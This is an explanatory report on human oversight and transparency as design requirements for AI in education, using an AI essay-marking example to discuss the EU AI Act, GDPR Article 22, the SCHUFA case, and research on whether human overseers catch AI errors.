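# Human oversight and transparency as design requirements for AI in education and everyday life

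## What the two requirements are and who sets them

Governments, international organisations and standards bodies increasingly require human oversight and transparency for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Transparency means giving information about a system to the people who use it or are affected by its results. It can take the form of a notice that an AI system is in use or that a person is talking to one, or a label on content that AI made or altered. It can also be documentation, in which the maker describes what a system is for, how well it works and where it fails, or an explanation to a particular person of why the system produced a particular result.

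Both requirements apply well beyond schools. They are demanding to meet in education because most of the people affected are children, and a mark or an admission decision can shape a career.

### One essay and one suggested mark

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) offers non-binding advice to teachers and school leaders. In one of its examples, a school pilots a generative AI tool, meaning software that produces new text from patterns in existing text, to help mark pupils' written work. The tool analyses grammar, structure, coherence and relevance, then proposes a score and feedback, which teachers review and edit. The school is worried about accuracy and bias, and about uploading pupils' work to an outside platform.

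Suppose the tool proposes 12 out of 20 for an essay that deserves 15. Oversight would mean that the teacher can catch and correct the error before it reaches the pupil. Transparency would mean that both she and the pupil can find out why the tool proposed 12.

| | Human oversight | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Holds each mark back until the teacher confirms it, lets her change it, and keeps a record of both figures | Shows which passages and which marking criteria led to the 12; comes with documentation of the maker's tests and the known errors |
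| The school | Names the person who checks marks, trains her, and gives her the time and authority to overrule the tool | Tells pupils and parents about the tool, and has a procedure for explaining a disputed mark |
| The teacher | Reads the essay and decides | Gives the pupil reasons for the final mark in words the pupil can follow |

If the product shows no reasons, the teacher can check the 12 only by marking the essay from scratch, so the product saves her no work. If it shows its reasons but locks the mark, she can see the error but can't correct it. Each requirement is weak without the other, which partly explains why official texts often pair them.

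The European Commission turns much of this into questions for staff, such as whether the teacher can detect a mistake, whether educators can override the tool, and whether the provider has clearly documented how the tool makes decisions. The Commission advises that a "no" need not rule the tool out but does call for a further step, such as going back to the provider or adding a safeguard. The questions are sensible, but they are addressed to the teacher and the school, even though the company that built the tool determined most of the answers before the school saw it.

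### Principle, rule of use and design requirement

Principles, rules of use and design requirements often appear together, but they are different kinds of statement. "AI should be transparent" is a principle. It gives a direction but is too general for anyone to prove that a marking tool fails it. "Teachers must check marks" is a rule of use, which tells people what to do with a product, whatever its design. "The product must show the evidence for a mark and let the teacher change it" is a design requirement. It specifies what the product must do, and someone with a copy of the software could check whether it does.

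Real oversight and transparency depend most on design requirements, because a rule of use can only work if the product lets people follow it. In the Commission's essay case, teachers "remain responsible" for reviewing the suggestions "so that human oversight is maintained". But a teacher who gets thirty essays and a column of bare numbers can properly check only a handful, even though she is responsible for all thirty. If the product also marks the relevant passages, the rule becomes more realistic to follow, even for a tired teacher working in the evening.

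A provider also makes a design decision just once, for all the schools that buy the product, whereas teachers have to follow a rule of use again with every essay.

Developers of older educational software judged, while building it, whether a given technique suited a given teaching purpose. General-purpose models were not made for classrooms but can be used there for many tasks, and the European Commission observes that the job of judging their suitability is shifting from developers to teachers. This is a move in the wrong direction, because it relies more on rules of use and on people who know less about the system than its makers do.

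A design requirement is not sufficient on its own. A provider can fit a "change mark" button that no teacher presses, and a requirement that is easy to inspect may also be easy to meet without improving oversight in practice. No product can make a head teacher set aside time for checking. The button is still worth having, because without it even a diligent teacher can't change the mark.

### Who is who

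EU law has names for the parties that are also useful outside the EU. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the essay case, the company is the provider and the school is the deployer. The overseer is the person assigned to check the system. Here that is the teacher, but elsewhere it may be an examiner, a safeguarding lead, a parent or the user. The affected person is whoever the result is about, here the pupil, who may never use the software.

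The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties along these lines. The provider of a high-risk system (one in a category on which the Act places its strictest duties for permitted uses) will have to build in logging and oversight measures, write detailed documentation, and give the deployer clear information. When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer has to give this explanation because it makes the decision. A school can pass on only what it knows, so if the product exposes nothing about the 12, the school can explain little. In practice, a good explanation to a pupil depends first on how the provider designed the product.

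Many companies that sell to schools build their products on another company's language model, so they may in turn depend on that company for the facts they need for their documentation.

At home, a fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot on her phone is the user, the affected person and, unless a parent steps in, the only overseer. She has no school to read the provider's documentation or switch the chatbot off.

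### The kinds of system

*Artificial intelligence in education* (Shaheed, 2024), a report to the United Nations General Assembly by the Special Rapporteur on the right to education, drew on 83 questionnaire responses, which mentioned some 80 distinct AI applications. Shaheed found the field hard to track because many uses need no official permission. She also found that most of the evidence that the tools work comes from their developers. The provider's documentation is therefore often the only account of a tool that a school can read.

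Adaptive learning software adjusts the content, pace or difficulty of lessons to each pupil. It makes far more small choices in a lesson than a teacher could approve one at a time. The European Commission warns that pupils may miss harder tasks if past performance alone sets their level. Automated marking ranges from scoring multiple-choice answers to the essay tool above. The stakes depend on whether the result helps a student learn (formative assessment) or counts towards a grade or certificate (summative assessment).

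Exam monitoring software watches students, usually through a webcam, for signs of cheating. It may track a student's eye movements, but EU law forbids using them to infer that the student is anxious. Early-warning systems combine attendance, grades and other records to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Their output is a prediction about a child, so an overseer cannot check it against a known answer as she could with a sum.

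AI tutors explain, set problems and respond to a pupil's attempts. Some are meant to ask questions and withhold the answer, and Shaheed describes tools that do this while sending the teacher real-time reports on the pupil's progress. These reports let the teacher step in, but she does not approve each sentence before the pupil reads it. Companion chatbots offer conversation for its own sake, often as a friend or partner, and there is usually no teacher to receive reports.

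Outside school, recommender systems choose and order the videos, posts or products that a person sees. Assistants that act for a user, often called agents, go further than chatbots by breaking a goal into steps and carrying them out. Users can ignore a chatbot's bad answer if they notice it, but an assistant may already have sent a mistaken message.

These types overlap. A tutor may contain a marking tool, and the same general-purpose chatbot may serve as a tutor and a companion at different times. AI features also appear in ordinary word processors and image editors, and the European Commission notes that they are sometimes not clearly disclosed.

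### Who writes requirements, and with what force

Companies publish their own policies, but other organisations write many of the requirements. Governments and parliaments pass laws and issue guidance. Intergovernmental organisations, such as UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), draft texts for their member states. Standards bodies publish technical specifications, and professional societies, such as the engineers' association IEEE, publish some too. Charities also write codes and guidance, especially on children.

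A text's legal force depends more on what kind of text it is than on how firmly it is worded. *Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, February 2026) sorts the main international texts by legal force. The AI Act is at the binding end because it is a regulation, which places duties directly on providers and deployers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so it affects companies through what those states then do.

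Technical standards are voluntary, but providers in the EU have a strong reason to follow some of them. Some standards carry a "presumption of conformity" once the EU cites them in its Official Journal, which means that a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the corresponding part of the law unless someone shows otherwise. Providers will tend to build what these standards describe, so how they are drafted matters.

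Guidance is official advice that nobody is fined for ignoring. As of 2024, according to an OECD review that Chumachenko and colleagues cite, most jurisdictions relied on non-binding guidance for generative AI in education, and only a minority proposed regulation specific to the sector. But if an education authority copies guidance into its contracts, every supplier that signs must follow it. Individual schools vary in how far they can do this, because in some countries a central authority does the buying.

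Chumachenko and colleagues read and coded these texts and found broad agreement on transparency, accountability and the protection of children's data. Because they studied documents, this agreement may not extend to practice. They also found a shortage of education-specific indicators, the measures a ministry could use to check whether schools and suppliers follow the texts.

### From seven requirements to a law

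The pairing of oversight and transparency in current EU rules goes back to the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group released a first draft of its guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

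The first chapter of the group's guidelines deals with ethical principles, and the second, according to the online summary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, translates them into requirements that systems should meet throughout their life cycle. A third chapter adds a list of questions for developers and deployers. Organisations tried the list out in the second half of 2019, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020. Providers assessed themselves, but the content was already fairly specific. On oversight, the group named arrangements in which a person approves each output (human in the loop), watches the system and steps in (human on the loop), or also decides whether to use the system at all (human in command). On transparency, it asked that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, learn its capabilities and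 limits, and get explanations that suit them.

FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, said at the time that the seven requirements were not binding but could shape future EU legislation, which they did. The Commission's 2026 booklet for teachers still groups its questions under much the same headings, though fairness and diversity are now separate.

UNESCO extended the two requirements worldwide on 23 November 2021, when its General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states apply "on a voluntary basis". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that welcomed the Recommendation, put the number of those states at 193 in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). The Recommendation lists human oversight and transparency next to each other among its ten principles. UNESCO (2021) defined oversight more broadly than the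 EU group had, including public oversight as well as oversight by individuals, and insisted that ethical and legal responsibility must always be traceable to a person or a legal entity. It also linked the two principles by saying that people should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a named member of staff who can review and correct the decision, which would suit the pupil with the wrong mark.

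UNESCO also acknowledged that transparency can conflict with privacy, safety and security. For example, fully explaining what triggers an alert in exam monitoring helps honest candidates understand the system, but it also makes the system easier for dishonest candidates to evade.

The Recommendation is weak as a set of instructions, though, because it addresses "AI actors", which it defines to include researchers, companies, public bodies and end users. It says that all of them together should make algorithms explainable, so no single one has failed if an algorithm isn't. The AI Act avoids this problem by assigning duties specifically to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. The Commission also explains there that it acted because it is often impossible to find out why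 a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly.

The Act also added provisions that were missing earlier. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch complained that the draft had nothing like UNESCO's language on the rights of people affected by AI, but the final version includes a right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 50 requires providers to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable form; the 2019 list did not mention labels. The Commission's summary for teachers covers oversight much more briefly. It says that a high-risk system needs "appropriate human oversight measures", and a company could read this as anything from putting a warning in the manual to hiding a grade until a teacher has approved it.

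## Human oversight: what a person must be able to do

The phrase "appropriate human oversight measures" condenses Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists five things an overseer must be able to do. How the software must support them depends on the overseer's place in the process, since a teacher who sees every mark needs different controls from one who sees a weekly chart.

### In, on and over the loop

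The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, the mark of 12 that the essay-marking tool proposed has no effect until the teacher confirms or changes it, so no marks go out if she is off sick.

With a human on the loop, the tool sends marks to pupils automatically while the teacher watches a dashboard and steps in if something looks odd, such as a whole class scoring below 8. If she is off sick, the marks go out unchecked. A person over the loop sees few individual marks or none. A head of department, for example, might decide whether to use the tool, for which year groups, and how many errors the school will tolerate, then look at the results once a term. This is close to the EU expert group's "human in command". People use these labels loosely, especially "over the loop", so a school learns more by asking the supplier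 what happens to the marks when nobody is watching.

Approving every output takes the most staff time. It is probably excessive for comments on a first draft, because the pupil can ignore a bad comment and the teacher will read the next draft anyway. For a mark that counts towards a certificate, an on-the-loop design means accepting that some pupils will receive wrong marks before anyone acts.

The arrangements can also run side by side. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone tracks the system's behaviour over a longer period and retrains or redesigns it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report while a designer watches for a gradual loss of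 accuracy across many cases. The same division of work suits AI marking of school essays. A teacher with thirty essays has little chance of noticing that the tool takes half a mark off pupils who write in their second language. Someone at the company with 10,000 essays could notice that pattern, but won't know that a particular pupil's 12 should have been a 15.

### Presence, appeals and audits

A person can be present without overseeing anything. If the teacher logs in, selects all thirty marks and clicks "approve", the school nominally has a human in the loop. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability, Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires the person to be able to override the system, not just be present. Bauer adds that outsiders can see only whether the school followed the procedure of appointing someone and training her. That is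 a poor guide to whether she would catch an error.

An appeal starts only after a pupil has received a mark and complained about it. Appeals therefore miss most marks that are too high, because hardly anyone appeals against a 15 that should have been a 12. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects, and includes reversing faulty decisions. On that definition, the person who hears an appeal may well be overseeing the disputed mark, but nobody has looked at the marks that pupils didn't dispute.

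An audit tests the system across many cases. Examiners might re-mark 200 essays blind and find that the tool marked 8% of them wrongly, but this wouldn't correct the marks of pupils outside the sample. Gaube and colleagues would count regular audits as systemic oversight, provided that someone can act on the results by retraining the tool or changing how the school uses it. A school needs audits to know whether the tool is good enough to use, but they don't replace a teacher's review of individual essays.

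### The five abilities in Article 14

The duty falls first on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build measures into the product where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For educational uses that the Act classes as high-risk, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them by sixteen months.

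The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For a marking tool, this implies that documentation should reach the teacher, not just whoever signed the contract. If the company never tested the tool on poetry, the teacher should see a notice saying so when she uploads poems. To monitor the tool, she needs to see how marks are distributed over time, so that she can spot a sudden drop after a software update. The provider may itself lack some of the facts. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a hiring system built on another company's model and found that missing information from that company can weaken oversight down to the deployer.

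A person overseeing an AI system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to its rejection. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when the output is usually right. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy a lenient reading of this provision, but it would probably do little. A grading system could go further by hiding its suggested mark until the teacher has entered her own, or by mixing in essays with known marks and telling her afterwards how she did. Experiments would be needed to establish whether such features work. Sterz and colleagues find the provision out of place because it singles out one psychological effect and omits exhaustion, motivation and other biases.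 *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a different objection, that the law puts this duty on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. The teacher needs to know whether the 12 is a firm estimate or the middle of a range from 9 to 15, so the product should show the range, if there is one, along with the passages and criteria behind the mark. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Article covers understanding the output but never mentions the input. If the scanner dropped page three of the essay, the teacher may interpret the 12 correctly and still pass on a wrong mark, unless the product also shows her the text that the tool processed.

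Besides overriding the system's output, the Article covers disregarding or reversing it and deciding not to use the system in a particular situation. The teacher therefore needs to be able to edit a mark, take an essay out of the tool and mark it by hand, and recall a mark that has already gone out.

The last ability is to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a marking tool, a safe state might mean holding every unsent mark and keeping the records intact. It also matters who can press the button. If only the supplier's help desk can pause the tool, a teacher who finds a fault at ten at night can't stop the marks going out at eight the next morning.

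These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every product needs every feature, and Sterz and colleagues expect this to cause legal uncertainty. They also object, fairly, that the list mixes a concrete button with something as vague as understanding limitations. Article 14 of the Act is more exact about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for exam marks, although examiners have long used second marking.

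### The people a school must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, such as a school that uses a high-risk system. The school must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system runs. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the school must tell those people that it is using the system.

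Authority is probably the most demanding item on the list. A newly qualified teacher who needs the head's permission to change a mark doesn't have it, however well she knows the subject. The list doesn't mention time. A sensible school will treat time as part of "necessary support", but the Article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

The school must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is shorter than a school year, so if a pupil queries an October mark in June, the record of the tool's proposal and the teacher's changes may be gone.

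### Four conditions and 120 essays

Articles 14 and 26 list abilities and qualifications without defining what makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues tried to supply the definition. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts, and an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all of them:

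- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

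Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The framework is conceptual, so it gives no threshold or measurement. It is most useful for identifying what is missing.

A teacher might have one evening to review 120 essays, with no access to the marking criteria. An AI tool has proposed a mark for each, and the marks go out at eight the next morning. Reading and judging an essay properly takes her ten minutes, so all 120 would take twenty hours. She has two hours, or one minute per essay.

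The "change mark" button works, but it gives her causal power only over the essays she reaches before eight. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, and note that extreme time pressure can also take away causal power. Her button is close to a pseudo-option for most of the pile, because she won't reach those essays in time.

She lacks epistemic access. She can tell a good essay from a weak one, but without the criteria she can't tell whether this one earns 12 or 15. Even with all twenty hours, she could only compare the tool's mark with her own standard, and where they differed she wouldn't know which to trust.

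The teacher's self-control may be failing by the fiftieth essay. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and they count exhaustion as a further obstacle. Even if she has excellent intentions, circumstances can weaken them. If the school asks for a written justification for every mark she changes and none for those she confirms, she has a reason to leave doubtful marks alone. Her roles may also conflict, for instance if the school also judges her by her pupils' results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, connects intentions to the quality of the job, since designers can't prevent ill will but can make the work satisfying enough that people are more likely to want to do it well.

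Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If so, the teacher is not responsible for most of the errors that get through, even though the school's policy names her as the responsible person. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Overseers may sense this themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

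The remedy is partly product design and partly staffing. The provider can show the criteria on the screen. The school can move the deadline, or have the teacher mark twelve essays properly in her two hours and admit that nobody has checked the other 108. A tool that picks out the twelve essays with the most doubtful marks would help, though she would then depend on its ability to detect its own mistakes.

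### When human involvement is "meaningful"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An explanatory recital adds that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child.

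An obvious way to get around the word "solely" is to have a person press a key at the end and call the decision human. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to its clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

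The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused applicants in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no information about the logic of the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have that information to give. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

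On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for a decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A marking company whose scores schools adopt nearly every time is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker for a single homework mark, which would hardly count as a significant effect, than for an exam result that decides a university place, which probably would. It is also weaker when a school runs the tool itself and holds the relevant information, because the Court was partly concerned with a gap between separate organisations. How far SCHUFA applies to schools is therefore open to legal argument. A log in which teachers changed none of 3,000 marks would be awkward evidence for the school, even though a nearly perfect tool would produce the same log.

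The UK has since loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that strict limits remain for especially sensitive data.

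The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a consultation on 31 March 2026 on its draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the ICO expects employers to ensure that human involvement is active and genuine, and that the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A teacher who clicks "approve all" has the authority but is hardly active. Such cases may be common, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

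Her click has different consequences in the EU and the UK. If the marks are significant decisions, an EU school would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. A UK school could usually go ahead, but it would have to give pupils safeguards, including a way to challenge the result.

### A thousand marks and one reviewer

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions will make mistakes, including changing marks that were right. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 essays and gets 80 wrong, judged against the correct marks settled by a panel. A reviewer then checks all 1,000. She corrects 60% of the 80 wrong marks, which is 48, and misses the other 32. She also wrongly changes 5% of the 920 right marks, which is 46. That leaves 32 + 46 = 78 wrong marks, two fewer than before she checked them.

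The 60% is her hit rate: the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches and puts right. The 5% is her false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes. The false-alarm rate looks small, but it applies to a group more than eleven times as large. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

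With 8% of marks wrong and a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 5.2%. Her 5% only just passes. The same reviewer has a very different effect on a better or a worse tool:

| Wrong marks from the tool, per 1,000 | She corrects | She spoils | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 80 | 48 | 46 | 78 |
| 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 |

Her checking is well worth having with the worst tool, but with the best one the school would get fewer wrong marks without it. In practice, her rates would probably change with the tool's quality, since people check a reliable system less closely, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic. It also treats all errors as equal, although changing a 12 to a 13 matters less than failing a pupil who should have passed.

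For the tool with 80 errors, halving her false-alarm rate to 2.5% would leave 55 wrong marks, while raising her hit rate from 60% to 80% would leave 62. A product that makes her recheck the evidence before she changes a mark could therefore help more than one that prompts her to be suspicious, as long as it doesn't also discourage her from making good corrections.

The school can't learn any of this from the log. She would look diligent because the log would show 94 changed marks, although 46 of those changes made the marks less accurate. To find out her hit rate and false-alarm rate, someone has to re-mark a sample independently, including essays whose marks she didn't change.

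## Whether overseers catch errors, and what design can change

Most evidence on how often overseers catch errors comes from experiments, because experimenters can decide in advance which outputs will be wrong. The results are mostly discouraging. They also vary a lot by task, and only a few of the experiments involve teachers.

### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. His argument against them runs as follows:

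1. The policies let a public body use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it, so they assume that people can do the overseeing.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do it reliably.
3. The policies therefore don't give the protection they promise.
4. They also do harm. Having an overseer makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt, and when it fails she takes the blame in place of the company that sold it and the officials who chose it.

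In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court assumed that human overseers would catch a tool's errors. When sentencing defendants, judges could consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that if the court wouldn't have allowed COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it needed evidence that judges can tell a bad score from a good one, and there was very little of it.

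Green's evidence that people can't do the job of oversight includes cases where they trusted a system too much and cases where they wrongly overrode it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithmic advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Telling overseers to be more sceptical won't fix this, because they may be sceptical of the wrong outputs. In other studies Green cites, automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify the machine's work, and explanations sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

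Green wants a government agency, before it adopts a tool, to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification. He does not want governments to let algorithms run without an overseer. Before buying a marking tool, for example, an education authority would have to show that teachers catch the tool's errors. Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the draft AI Act that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

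Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who tracks a tool's errors over a year and has it retrained.

### Replies to Green

People can sometimes oversee algorithms well, so the claim that they can't is too general. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine says that child-welfare experts in the UK have corrected bad algorithmic advice and that millions of people have spotted factual errors by chatbots. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions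 and then searched for more candidates themselves.

These cases weaken Green's generalisation but not his conclusion about the burden of proof. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, a buyer needs evidence about the setting in question. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reach a similar conclusion. In their experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The researchers want the AI Act to require tests of oversight.

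Another reply is that an overseer who catches only three errors in ten still does some good, provided that she spoils few correct results. To show that the policies fail altogether, Green has to show that people's corrections do at least as much harm as good. He claims this, and the evidence from American judges supports it, but a teacher with a marking scheme may do better than a judge predicting someone's future behaviour.

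Another reply is that a school may owe a pupil a human decision even if a machine would have been right slightly more often. Green partly accepts this. Following Reuben Binns, he says that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis, though he also notes doubts about a general right to have a person decide. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that oversight can promote. It adds that people are more likely to trust a system if they know that a person is involved. This trust is not by itself a reason for oversight, because trust in an overseer who checks nothing is the false security that worries Green.

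The reply from dignity is a good one, but a school must do more to satisfy it than it may seem. If a pupil deserves to have somebody read her essay and answer for the mark, then a teacher who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't given her that, however accurate the tool is. The reply also leaves the hard question of how many extra wrong marks are acceptable. A school that keeps its teachers in charge for this reason should know roughly how many it is accepting, and at some number pupils would prefer the machine.

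### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experimental studies and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

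On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

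The first comparison suggests that AI help could improve marking in a school where teachers now mark everything by hand. The second suggests that if a school already has a tool that marks better than its teachers, their corrections may make the marks less accurate on average.

The averages don't predict what will happen with any particular marking tool, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments include people creating things with AI as well as people checking its decisions, so "combination" covers much more than oversight. The paper describes its own checks of the automated pipeline, on 30 papers at each stage, as a sanity check.

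### Recruiters, bankers and clinicians

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and played a game about repaying money. The researchers used the results to build two kinds of AI adviser: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and a "fair" one that used neither.

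Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some had no AI, others had the fair adviser, and the rest had the generic one. The researchers told participants which adviser they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

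In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

Someone who ignored the AI and picked at random between the two applicants would agree with it about half the time, so the 55% figure isn't evidence of blind obedience. The worrying result is that the warning made no difference. Participants did have a financial reason to disregard it, since the generic adviser was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. A school might create a similar conflict if it told teachers that a tool marks down pupils who write in their second language, and then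 judged those teachers on how quickly they finished their marking. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that published a summary of the study, concluded that human oversight is not enough on its own to prevent discrimination.

A medical study measured automation bias more directly. Bauer, citing a review of the field, describes a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Each clinician worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between them matter less. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias. Because this is a share of errors rather than scans, it doesn't mean that clinicians followed bad advice nearly half the time, and the AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused.

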